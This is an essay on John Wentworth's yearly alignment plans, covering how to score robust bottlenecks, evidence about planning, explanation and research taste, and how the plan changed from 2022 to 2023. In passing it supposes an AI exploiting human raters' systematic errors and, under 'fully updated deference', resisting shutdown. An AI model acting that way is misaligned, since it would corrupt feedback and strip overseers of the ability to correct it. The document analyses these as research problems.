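The calculation so far assumes that one of the four listed plans will turn out to be right. In a field like solid-state electronics in 1940, the planner should keep back a share u for plans that nobody has listed. If q is the chance that C blocks those plans too, its score becomes:

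(1 − u) × 0.9 + u × q

With u at 0.8, C scores 0.90 if q is 0.9 but only 0.26 if q is 0.1. Problem A scored far worse on the listed plans, but if it had a 0.3 chance of blocking the unlisted ones, its score would be 0.08 + 0.24 = 0.32, which is higher than 0.26. The less a field understands its subject, the larger u should be and the less the planner's list matters. When u is large, the score depends almost entirely on q, which the planner can't get by counting because nobody has thought of the plans it concerns.

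The score also leaves out how hard the problem is. If a researcher has a 2% chance of solving C and a 10% chance of solving A, multiplying these chances by the original scores gives 0.018 for C and 0.04 for A, so A is the better choice. The score also leaves out how many people already work on a problem, and the twentieth researcher on C may add less than the first on A.

Solving a bottleneck may not unblock any of the plans that depend on it, either. In the table, a planner who solves only C still can't carry out plan 1 without A, or plans 2 and 3 without B. The planner has to solve both B and C to unblock plans with half the total weight. A high score means that many plans need the problem solved, but the planner still has to check what else those plans need.

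### Abstraction on three routes

*The Plan* (2023) contains Wentworth's fullest case that abstraction is a robust bottleneck. He describes three quite different routes to aligned AI and argues that people on each would get stuck on this same problem. He doesn't expect to persuade most readers, only to convince them that a sane person could hold this view.

One route, Wentworth's own, uses interpretability to retarget the search, which means giving the AI a new goal. Suppose researchers use an existing technique to find and edit small components of a network that seem to match a human concept. The components turn out to be polysemantic, meaning that each is involved in several unrelated concepts. Wentworth thinks this happens because researchers picked neurons, or some other part that is easy to measure, and assumed that the network uses those parts as its units of meaning. To find the real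 units, he thinks, they need a theory of which concepts a network will form and how it stores them. They also need a precise account of the human concepts they are translating into.

People who want a theory of agents run into the problem of abstraction when they try to define even very simple agents. A bacterium copies itself, and a researcher might want a program that checks whether anything in a physics simulation does the same. The copies won't match atom for atom, so the researcher has to say what makes one clump of matter a copy of another. Wentworth estimates that this is about 80% of the problem. Goals raise a similar difficulty. Someone who plants a tree wants the actual tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. But "tree" is a concept in the planter's head, and nobody has a general method for matching such concepts to things in the world.

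Other researchers, such as Wei Dai, think alignment depends mostly on finding better philosophical methods. People are often wrong about what they want. Someone may say for years that they love their work while it makes them miserable, and an AI that learned from their approval would give them more of it. Wentworth estimates that 60–80% of philosophy is finding exact definitions for concepts people already use intuitively. A theory of abstraction would provide general tools for this. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* presents a related view, in which philosophers look for assumptions that split a subject into parts people can study separately. Its formal version builds on Wentworth's natural abstractions, so it is a second example of someone finding the connection useful, but not an independent discovery of it.

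The argument is easiest to follow for interpretability, where researchers have met the obstacle in real networks, but they may be able to get past it without Wentworth's theory. In the comments under *The Plan* (2023), a reader asked about dictionary learning, a technique for separating meanings that are mixed together in a network. Wentworth said he hadn't paid enough attention to it to answer confidently. On philosophy, he admitted that he probably couldn't state the other side's view well enough to pass for one of its supporters, so Wei Dai would be a better judge than Wentworth of what blocks Dai's plan.

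People also disagree about whether the problem can be solved. Some think the world is so intricate at every scale that a network's concepts will never separate into clean units. Wentworth used to think something similar but changed his mind, partly because of a book by Uri Alon that shows how much understandable structure there is in living cells. He also points out that information theory already has an exact definition, mutual information, that is as dependable as the ones he wants for concepts in general. For example, an engineer might want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. Even if the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever eavesdropper can still recover information from subtler statistical patterns, but if the mutual information is zero, the eavesdropper can learn nothing from it.

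This shows that such definitions can exist, but not that someone can find one for every concept that matters. One reader of the 2023 post couldn't picture where anyone would start representing helpfulness in Python. Nate Soares wrote in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023) that Wentworth's technical ideas about abstraction had not impressed him. Wentworth replied that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. By the end of that year, he and Lorell had a framework, natural latents, that no longer needed infinitely large systems. That is real progress, but it would be hard to use it to estimate the probability of solving the rest.

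### From the listed plans to the unlisted ones

Wentworth's case for the method depends on a step from plans people have thought of to plans they haven't. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. The listed plans rest on different assumptions.
2. If one subproblem blocks nearly all of them anyway, the cause is probably something about the task itself.
3. People following an unlisted plan, including the one that events will really follow, face the same task.
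4. So the subproblem probably blocks the unlisted plans too, which means that q is high.

This is like testing twelve wells in a town, finding arsenic in eleven, and expecting it in the thirteenth. The inference is sensible if the twelve wells are spread across the town, but much less so if they are all on one street.

A planner who writes every plan alone may produce plans too similar to show whether a problem is a robust bottleneck. For example, the question of how a finished theory would reach the companies that build advanced AI matters on all three of Wentworth's routes, so it might seem as robust a bottleneck as abstraction. A reader of the 2023 post raised this question, mentioning that some researchers join the big companies to learn which ideas the companies would accept. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't need to persuade them. He said that if his work with Lorell went unexpectedly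 well, the two of them would release a product that controls an image generator or a language model by changing its internals directly. Consumers would love it because it worked much better than prompting, and the companies would try to buy or copy it.

Wentworth may be right about that, but a planner who believes it will see almost no chance, on any route, that a lack of adoption blocks the plan. If the belief is wrong, writing three more plans wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the planner would bring the same belief to each. A plan by someone who expects companies to ignore good alignment research would be more useful here than another by Wentworth.

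The second premise fails if the planner describes a problem so broadly that it was bound to block every plan. "Understanding AI better" would get a nearly perfect score, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to do next. Abstraction is narrower, though perhaps not narrow enough. If understanding it would complete more than half the work of philosophy, it is less surprising that philosophers get stuck on it. A reader of *The Plan* (2025) felt that Wentworth's natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways. The reader distinguished objects, such as one particular rock, from concepts, such as rocks in general, and noted that people who study the meaning of language treat this distinction as basic. If objects and concepts need separate theories, then "abstraction" is at least two problems, and each may block fewer plans than the two do together.

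A planner can check for this by asking whether one definite result would help with all the plans. Wentworth's candidate is what he calls a grand theorem. It would establish that when a process such as evolution or training shapes a system, certain structures inside the system tend to match the natural abstractions in its surroundings. Interpretability researchers would learn which parts of a network to treat as units and what those units stand for. People studying agents would learn what a wide range of minds would recognize as a thing, and probably also as a copy of a thing, and could check the answer in trained networks. Philosophers would get a "pragmascope", an instrument much like the abstraction thermometer in the 2021 plan. The candidate is a good reply to the charge of vagueness because it shows what a single solution would look like, but nobody has proved the theorem, so whether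 such a solution exists is still an open question.

Planners can also raise a problem's score by excluding the plans it doesn't block. In the 2025 update, Wentworth describes natural abstraction as the most robust bottleneck for "(not-otherwise-doomed) plans". He says that understanding abstraction does not seem to be a bottleneck for half a dozen common "Dumb Ideas" he discussed in 2023, but that all of them are doomed. If any of these plans is not doomed, he has excluded evidence against his choice.

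One of them is alignment by default. Its supporters expect an AI to pick up human concepts naturally, so ordinary training on human feedback, with people fixing problems as they appear, might be enough. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of working. He expects the AI to learn the concepts but the feedback to go wrong, because human raters make systematic errors that an AI can learn to exploit. A 10% chance can still matter. If a planner puts the overall chance of a good outcome at 50%, this plan could account for up to a fifth of the good outcomes. At that share, putting it back on the list would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.72.

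Wentworth has a fair reason for leaving this plan out. He argues that extra effort improves humanity's chances only on problems that are hard to solve by ordinary trial and error, because developers will solve the others anyway. If alignment by default works, it will work without him, so he can ignore that possibility when choosing what to do.

The same defence doesn't cover plans that need somebody's work to succeed, such as handing alignment research over to AIs. Wentworth compares the humans in this plan to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The client's confusion limits the result far more than the expert's skill does. Wentworth concludes that people would still need to understand alignment better before they could delegate the research usefully. But this understanding could include a lot besides abstraction,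 such as knowing how to catch errors in AI-written research. Somebody who thought the plan was promising might reasonably rank the problem of catching those errors first.

Wentworth tested a very simplified version of one idea he dismisses. Theorists often start with this idea, which is to find whatever part of the world behaves like an agent and work out its goal statistically. A few years before the 2023 post, he looked for a simple probabilistic model hidden in the equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria steer by chemicals around them. The calculation was extremely unstable because the definition left far too much open. He took this to mean that the usual definitions of an agent leave out constraints, and that a theory of abstraction would probably supply some of them. The test is good evidence that the plan runs into trouble. Wentworth's view that a theory of abstraction would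 solve the problem is an interpretation, and he says nobody yet knows all the missing constraints. Still, trying a small version of a plan is a better way to find its obstacles than imagining them, and it can reveal obstacles nobody had listed.

### Whether other people arrive at the same problem

So far, nearly all the judgements about which problems block others have come from Wentworth. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, who wrote a detailed critique of his agenda, found his general story about abstraction very plausible. They were less sure that a theory of abstraction was necessary for understanding agents, or even a good first step. Wentworth agreed that outsiders had no clear way to see this yet, and thought people would first have to spend a lot of time trying and failing to build a theory of agents themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to check his choice now.

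Wentworth had suggested an outside check in 2022. If a bottleneck is robust, researchers who start with different agendas should run into it as they make progress, so more of them should end up working on it. He named two who had done so over roughly the previous year. They were Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, and Paul Christiano, who had devised HCH, the scheme Wentworth had mocked as an infinite bureaucracy. In *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth wrote that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had reached roughly the same problem by early 2022, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. He expected more of the field to follow, but he later lost that hope.

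Christiano's work converging on the same problem would be especially good evidence because he and Wentworth disagreed so strongly about what to build. But this is Wentworth's description of Christiano's and Garrabrant's work, and he described the shared problem loosely, as "abstraction, ontology identification, whatever you want to call it". An ontology here is the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world. Such a loose description makes it easier to count someone as having reached the same problem. It would also help to know how many researchers made progress over the same period and ended up working on different problems.

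The main objection is that these people talk to one another. Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of taking up abstraction if it really is a robust bottleneck, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Learning that one researcher took it up then triples the odds that it is a bottleneck, and learning that two did so independently multiplies them by nine. If the second researcher just followed the first, the odds only triple. If both got the idea from Wentworth, their choices are mostly evidence that he is persuasive.

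In *Research Reflections* (2025), Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, describes how this happens. For most of his decade in AI safety, he had seen researchers start on what felt like a common project, then disagree deeply about some matter of taste and go separate ways. In spring 2025, he gave a conference talk and had an excited discussion with Garrabrant afterwards. It was much like their earlier conversations, but this time the ideas felt like something he could use. Over the following weeks, he and his usual circle of colleagues seemed to arrive at a shared set of ideas, though he warns that the others may not see it that way.

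The long drift apart is some evidence against Wentworth's prediction that researchers converge as they progress, or at least suggests that convergence can take a very long time. Demski's circle eventually came together by talking to each other, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent arrivals. The best evidence for convergence in Demski's account is a paper by Sam Eisenstat, a member of the circle. Eisenstat disagrees with Wentworth on some philosophical points and sees his own work as heading in a different direction, but Demski considers the paper's mathematics a leap forward for Wentworth's programme. A critic's choice to extend the mathematics is stronger evidence than a supporter's would be. However, Eisenstat was building on Wentworth's work, so he didn't discover the problem independently.

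The influence can also be quite open. *Convergence of abstractions*, from a research group that lists a theory of abstraction among its directions, explains that it should be easier to point an AI at human values if the environment largely determines which abstractions minds form. It then introduces Wentworth's agenda as an existing approach. The group's members may have examined his argument carefully and found it sound, which would be some evidence for it. But they are reviewing his answer, and the check he proposed needs people who reach it from their own starting points.

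Even real convergence on a problem wouldn't settle whether a newcomer should work on it. As more people take up a problem, the case that it matters gets stronger, but each additional person usually contributes less. In 2023, when Wentworth listed work that other people could usefully do in parallel, he could think of only two pieces, one on corrigibility and one on a mathematical theory of how networks learn. Most other useful work seemed to him to require progress on abstraction first. Someone who accepts his whole argument might still do more good on one of those two pieces than on abstraction.

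Researchers could run a cleaner version of the check without waiting years to see how people's research directions change. Several people with different agendas could each write a few plans and list the problems blocking them before comparing lists. They would need to describe each problem narrowly enough that two people couldn't agree by accident. The lists still wouldn't be fully independent, because the writers would have read many of the same posts. But if someone who thought Wentworth's approach was doomed also wrote that they couldn't proceed without knowing which parts of a network correspond to its concepts, that would be better evidence that many plans depend on this problem than a list one person wrote alone.

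## Experiments on explaining, planning and predicting

Nobody seems to have tested whether writing an alignment plan makes a researcher better at choosing problems. A literature search in October 2026 found no trial in which some alignment researchers wrote plans while others carried on as usual. The available evidence comes from other tasks, such as solving puzzles, explaining how zips work and guessing which of two machine-learning methods scored higher.

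*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) has the closest design, though its participants didn't write the plans. They saw a plan and a draft that the language model GPT-4o had produced for a writing task, sometimes with a deliberate mistake in the plan. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, another answered what-if questions about the whole plan, a third answered both sets and a fourth answered neither. This is a sensible way to test whether questions about assumptions make people rely less on a bad plan. But the experimenters had planted the mistakes and so knew where they were, and nobody has that knowledge about a plan for aligning superhuman AI.

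### Planning a puzzle before the first move

Raemon, a LessWrong writer who runs planning workshops, has tested a few alignment researchers on planning. His *Exercise* (2024) uses Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules are blocks of words that the player can push around. Participants write a complete plan for a level before making a move, rather than learning it by trial and error. They guess how unfamiliar elements will behave, put a probability on each step going as expected, and estimate the chance that the whole plan will work. After carrying out the plan, they spend ten minutes considering what they could have done better. When he published the instructions, Raemon had tried them on about six people, including himself, and didn't know whether the skill would carry over to the problems he cared about.

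In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024), he describes one-to-one sessions with three junior alignment researchers. Each of them decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true, gave the assumption about a 70% chance, and carried out the plan. All three plans failed. Each researcher then did the same with a second doubtful assumption and a third, and failed both times. They gave these assumptions about a 70% chance too, except that one researcher went down to 60% on a later attempt.

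If nine forecasts at 70% were calibrated and independent, they would all fail with probability 0.3⁹, or about 2 times in 100,000. The result is much less conclusive than that, because each researcher made three attempts at the same level, and somebody who has misunderstood a level will probably carry the misunderstanding into the next plan. Counting one failure per person gives 0.3³, or about 3 in 100. The count also starts where people got stuck, so it leaves out the couple of easier levels that the two researchers new to the game had already planned their way through. Two failures in a row barely changed anyone's third estimate, which is more telling than the nine failures themselves.

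Raemon was most interested in how the participants got to 70%. They said aloud that they wouldn't normally find the assumption likely, but that the level was impossible without it, so they treated it as probably true. This argument can work in a puzzle because the designer guarantees a solution. A player who has ruled out every other route can conclude that the last one works, however odd it looks. But the participants were wrong to think they had ruled out the other routes. Suppose an assumption looks 10% likely on its own, and there's a 30% chance that the player has excluded everything else. The player should then give the assumption a probability of roughly 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%.

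Alignment may have no solution within reach. If a researcher correctly rules out every route but one, and that route needs an assumption that looks 10% likely, the assumption is still only 10% likely, and there is a 90% chance that no route works. The researcher may still be right to work on the remaining route, since effort can't help if the assumption is false, but shouldn't raise the odds in the plan to make the work feel worthwhile.

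A later group, which included some more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One person wrote a correct plan at the first attempt, and another got it wrong but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third made three attempts, gave each about a 50% chance of success, and was surprised by a mistake every time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would fail three times in a row at 50% one time in eight, so the estimates weren't obviously wrong. But the mistakes kept appearing in places this person hadn't thought to check, which shook them and left them unsure whether they believed in long-term planning at all. Raemon didn't assign people to the groups at random, so experience may not explain the difference.

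Research is harder than the puzzle in most ways, because a level is a small world with a known solution and players can see when they have solved it. But the designer also makes levels counterintuitive on purpose. Readers of Raemon's post disagreed about the lesson. One argued that if people reason this badly about unfamiliar things, they should distrust arguments that AI will end in disaster as much as plans to prevent it. Another replied that the participants had made the more specific error of believing whatever their plan needed. The second reader explains the sessions better, though three people are too few to establish how common the error is. Raemon also admits that his wider effort to train people for problems with poor feedback hasn't yet produced an outcome where he can say "okay this clearly helps".

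### Explaining how something works

A plan should explain how each step leads to the next, and psychologists have studied explanation much more thoroughly than alignment planning. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants gave lower ratings when asked again after writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it first in 16 Yale graduate students and then in groups of undergraduates.

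The illusion was much weaker for facts, stories and procedures, such as how to bake something. An author can write most of a plan as a procedure. "Prove the theorem, build the tool, apply it to a network" gives an order of work without explaining why the result would be a safe AI. Going by these experiments, writing that list would barely change the author's confidence unless the author also explained the mechanism, for instance how finding a concept inside a network lets somebody control what the network does with it.

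Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked Americans to explain how policies such as cap-and-trade for carbon emissions would work. The participants then rated their own understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for a position didn't moderate it in the same way. The result suggests that explaining a mechanism can change what people support as well as how much they think they know, which would be encouraging for plan writers.

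Only half of the finding has held up well. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the earlier experiments, with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions stayed about as extreme as before. Similarly, a researcher could discover that they can't explain step 3 of their plan and still recommend the same agenda.

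Explaining a mechanism lowers people's confidence that they understand it. But the participants were mostly explaining things they had never studied. An alignment researcher who has worked on a theory for five years may overestimate their understanding less, or may be fluent enough to make an incomplete explanation sound complete. An experimenter can compare an explanation of a zip with the real mechanism, but a researcher planning for an AI that doesn't exist yet has to notice gaps in the explanation without that comparison.

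### Late theses and imagined failures

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, they predicted an average of only 49 days. Only about 30% finished by the date they had called most likely.

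When the researchers had people think aloud while predicting, most described how the work would go and few mentioned how long similar work had taken before. In another experiment, recalling past projects made little difference by itself. The bias disappeared when participants also had to connect those projects to the present task and describe how it could take as long as they had. A plan revised every year is well suited to this, because it shows last year's dates next to what happened. But its author will learn little if they ignore that record when setting new dates or treat every past delay as a special case.

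Planning in more detail may make people more or less optimistic, depending on the kind of detail. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, found that people gave longer estimates for a task after listing its parts. Buehler and Griffin (2003), in *Planning, Personality, and Prediction*, found that people who worked out concrete plans for a task became more optimistic about when they would finish. A plausible explanation is that listing the parts reminds people of work they had forgotten, while a vivid story about doing the work leaves out the interruptions. This favours listing everything that has to happen over writing an attractive account of how it will happen.

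The evidence for imagining failure in advance is weaker than its reputation suggests. In a premortem, people assume that their plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the technique in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). He wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989) had found that imagining an event had already happened improved people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes by 30%. Their paper, *Back to the Future*, doesn't support that claim. They compared the explanations people gave for events, but the events had no true causes to check the explanations against. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the outcome to be certain. Whether they imagined it in the past or the future made little difference.

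Klein later ran a more direct test with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 participants a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic and had them criticize it in different ways. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The experiment didn't establish whether the plan deserved less confidence. A premortem would lower confidence in a good plan too, so researchers who already doubt their work should be careful about treating the drop as evidence against their plan.

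A sensible version for an alignment plan would be to write, "It is 2035, the theory is finished, and it made no difference." This treats the failure as certain, which is what mattered in the 1989 experiment. The author might then think of reasons such as a company ignoring the theory or a proof whose conditions no real network meets. Neither experiment measured whether such reasons are the right ones.

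### Picking the idea that will work

Research taste is a kind of prediction, and we can score predictions about machine-learning methods against experiments that have already been run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paired ideas that had the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare methods. They recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs from a part of the collection they describe as challenging. Each judgement took about nine minutes on average.

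The majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, where chance is 50%. The sample is small, so this result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 34% to 63%. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raises the score to 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates the figure. The experts may therefore have had some skill, though probably not much on pairs this hard.

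The experts didn't agree with each other much either. Wen and colleagues report that individual researchers matched the majority in their group of five 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match their group's majority about 69% of the time, because each vote helps to make the majority. The experts were also often swayed by mathematical complexity into choosing the idea that had failed, which should worry anyone choosing between elegant theories of alignment.

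A language model did better after training on past results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and let it search for earlier papers. It got 64.4% on the experts' pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585, while models of the time without this training performed at about chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model, which reached 77.1% after training on about 10,600 pairs. GPT-5 got 61.1% without the training.

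These models had thousands of questions with answers to learn from. Somebody who revises a research plan once a year has far fewer, and may never learn the answer to the largest one. Written reasoning was no substitute for outcomes in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, using its own explanations that had led to correct answers, and its accuracy was about 48%. They suspected that the explanations were often unsound even when the answer was right. People don't learn in the same way as language models, but a researcher who practises writing persuasive arguments for projects, and seldom finds out how the projects went, could also learn unsound reasoning.

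An idea that looks good on paper can also look worse once somebody carries it out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out ideas written by people or by an AI. They made about three changes to each idea, all to details of the experiment, so they still tested roughly what was proposed. The AI-written ideas lost significantly more of their promise when carried out than the human ones did. The human writers were also better at proposing work that was feasible in three months. The AI often called for experts or native speakers to label large amounts of output, a step the researchers always cut to save time and money. Praise for a plan that nobody has tried should therefore count for little, including praise from forum readers.

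In all these tasks, the goal is fixed and the question is which method will score higher. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to the choice an alignment researcher faces by asking experienced AI safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. Four researchers rated each set separately, then discussed it in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each judgement with those of the other pair, so partners couldn't raise the agreement rate by persuading each other.

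Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of the opposing pair 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among judgements marked as strongly confident. Part of the increase comes from dropping the less confident judgements, so the discussions don't account for all 15 points. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. Keeping only proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale raised the estimated agreement to 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the resulting 92 preferences 60% of the time.

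Baig and colleagues measured whether researchers agree, but they can agree that a bad project is good. Even so, the 53% is a good reason to show a plan to other people. If experienced researchers hardly agree when they rate a proposal alone, a planner's private opinion of a project is an unreliable guide, and discussing the project at least catches the misreadings.

### Training newcomers to plan

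Wentworth has taught in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, he claimed that his version of the programme saves participants at least three years in getting past "the same first few bad ideas" and starting on potentially useful work. If he is right, a few weeks of training improve a newcomer's choice of problem more than years of working alone.

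Wentworth had no comparison group, and he made the estimate in December 2022, only months after training his summer participants, so nobody could yet have observed a saving of three years. His figure is an experienced teacher's guess about how long these people would otherwise have spent on dead ends. In *MATS Models* (2022), he was more cautious about the individual exercises. He wrote that he had no idea whether the workshops teach the skills in a lasting way, though he knew that people reported getting a lot out of doing them once.

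The exercise closest to writing a plan is the Game Tree of Alignment. Participants list strategies for aligning AI, then how each would fail, how somebody might patch the failure, and how the patch would fail. When the tree becomes unwieldy, they look across its branches for robust bottlenecks. About 15 people did this in one shared document in summer 2022. Wentworth found the result delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

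As evidence that this works, Wentworth pointed out that Paul Christiano spent years on what Wentworth considered dead ends, then reached the abstraction problem within months of adopting a similar method of proposing schemes and trying to break them. This is a single case, and a teacher who counts arriving at his own problem as success can't easily tell whether he has trained his students or persuaded them to share his views. It would be fairer to have someone who disagrees with Wentworth judge the projects.

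*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), by a participant named Rohan, describes the next round of training. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In one early session, they had to predict where a metal ball would land after rolling off a ramp and place a cup to catch it, ideally on the first try. Later weeks covered experiments, writing, theory and strategy. On the first day of the last week, which was for planning, participants answered questions about which problems in the field matter most and what they were doing about them. They used the answers to write plans on the second day and heard Wentworth's comments on the third.

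Rohan found the questions very useful, but felt unable to make a great plan because he didn't know how to divide his time between learning and doing research. He thought the feedback would have been more useful if his plan had been more concrete, and that he could have got most of the value by reading Wentworth's posts. He got more from studying Wentworth's 2022 update. Before a final question session, he tried to understand every explicit and implicit belief in it, which gave him several questions whose answers he found useful. For a newcomer who doesn't know enough to write a good plan, analyzing an experienced researcher's plan may be a better exercise.

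*How (not) to choose a research project* describes how some researchers used a similar tree to choose a project. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows down to the problems that make it hard, and did the same for each of those problems. They concluded that all their earlier ideas were bad. They then settled on studying the properties of selected systems, a subject close to Wentworth's, and wrote that nobody had convinced them it was a waste of time. The account is a believable example of people finding faults in their ideas, but surviving their friends' criticism is a weak test of the project they chose.

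Satisfaction surveys can't supply the missing evidence. Participants in the summer 2023 programme, which had many mentors besides Wentworth, rated their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 out of 10 on average. Half of them said they might otherwise have spent the summer doing independent research, so people who did that would have been a natural comparison group.

### From finding gaps to choosing problems

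The best-supported part of the practice is explaining how each step works, which helps people find gaps in their understanding. Premortems are effective at lowering confidence, and comparing the present project with past ones corrects overly optimistic completion dates. Raemon's sessions, which involved very few people, also suggest that planners need to be less confident. There is much less evidence that the practice helps people choose better problems. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that judgement improves with many known outcomes, which a yearly plan can't provide, and Baig and colleagues' results favour discussing a proposal with others. Only Wentworth's three-year estimate is directly about choosing better problems.

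A programme like MATS could test this by picking half of each intake at random to write and revise plans. A few years later, judges who didn't know which half each person had been in could compare their projects. The judges could tell quite easily whether the experiments had worked, but they would have to use their own research taste to decide whether the problems had been worth solving.

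## What changed in "The Plan" from 2022 to 2025

No trial shows whether yearly plans help researchers choose better problems, but Wentworth's posts let readers compare what he expected with what happened. He hadn't posted a 2026 edition as of early December 2026, but the last three came out in the final days of December.

### 2022: a wider target

Wentworth began *The Plan − 2022 Update* by reporting that things were going pretty well. The odds of better than 50/50 he had published the year before allowed for the planning fallacy and unpleasant surprises. He now disclosed that he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, based on his gut feeling about the rate of progress. He had expected to spend about three years on the core theory of agents and five on crossing the theory-practice gap, with the two kinds of work mixed together and most of the theory coming earlier. By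 the 2022 update, he thought about seven years remained.

Readers have only his word that he held this estimate in 2021, but from December 2022 anyone could check it. The core theory was due around the end of 2024 and the whole plan around the end of 2029.

The biggest change to the plan concerned what goal to give a superhuman AI. Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility until then, partly because he doubted that it was a coherent idea. The lists of properties people wanted from a corrigible AI seemed to him like collections of unrelated tricks. MIRI's attempts to define it mathematically had also conflicted with expected utility maximization, the standard model of rationality, in which an agent picks the action with the best average outcome by its own standards. He also expected value learning to supply the useful parts of corrigibility, because people want an AI that lets them correct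 it, and an AI that had learned what people want would therefore let them.

In a conversation that year, Yudkowsky reversed this last argument. If people value corrigibility, then a mathematical account of human values has to include an account of corrigibility, or at least of the parts people care about. Value learning therefore also requires solving the hard mathematics of corrigibility, which makes that mathematics a robust bottleneck. Wentworth noted that this was his own takeaway and perhaps not the point Yudkowsky intended. The argument persuades only people who think, as Wentworth does, that researchers must be able to express a goal precisely before they can give it to an AI.

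Wentworth went back to MIRI's old results and found them unimpressive. People had tried a few hacks, which hadn't worked. The only real barrier he saw was the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure what its operators want has a reason to accept correction, because the correction tells it something. Once it has learned all it can from them, it no longer has that reason and may resist being switched off. Wentworth took this as a sign that researchers had described the AI's goals in the wrong mathematical form. He expected there to be ways around the problem, but thought anyone's first idea would probably fail.

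He also came across an older argument of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI that is building another AI, and knows that it makes mistakes, would want the new AI to accept correction for much the same reasons that people do. Aliens and machines might therefore all arrive at the same concept. One reader found this circular, because if corrigibility isn't a natural concept, the first AI would pass on its goals in some other way and never need it.

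Wentworth concluded that corrigibility might be a real concept, but he did not make it his new target. He thought he shouldn't settle on a target in advance. Human values, corrigibility, doing what the operator means and imitating people were all candidates. Researchers would have to find out, mostly by looking, which of them an AI could naturally express in its own concepts. Ambitious value learning remained the long-term goal.

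He was most excited that researchers seemed to be converging on a common set of problems. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He expected this to produce more strategies for reading and writing a network's concepts directly, and fewer that relied on convoluted training schemes. Although his 40% estimate meant he thought the shift more likely not to happen in that time, he described what he expected "as that shift occurs" and called the prospect great news if his extrapolation was roughly right, so a reader could easily think he was predicting it.

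Wentworth reported one clear miss in his own work, which was that his hope of having efficient algorithms for computing natural abstractions by mid-2022 "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A related calculation inside an image-generating network "worked quite well". Theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and practice slightly slower. He noted that this pattern could be a sign that a theory was becoming disconnected from reality, but considered the difference too small to worry about yet.

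He had also spent less time on both kinds of work than he had planned. In the first half of the year he had said yes to nearly every conference and workshop, which he called a mistake, and he now declined most of them by default. Training newcomers and writing up introductory arguments took up much of his remaining time.

He cut a passage on timelines from the post but shared it when a reader asked. He thought deep learning was about one advance away from human-level AI, one as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models. He gave a 20–30% chance that this advance would take only about five years. He gave a 5–10% chance to another route, in which somebody would connect many GPT-style models and they would become more capable by communicating with each other.

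### 2023: choosing the target later

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) restates the plan from the beginning, and Wentworth wrote the next two posts as updates to it. Step 2 no longer commits researchers to ambitious value learning. Instead, they look through the AI's internal concepts for a good target, then retarget the search toward it. This became the central route in 2023. In 2022, Wentworth had mentioned retargeting as one example of a strategy that reads and writes a network's concepts, and had warned that it made fairly strong assumptions.

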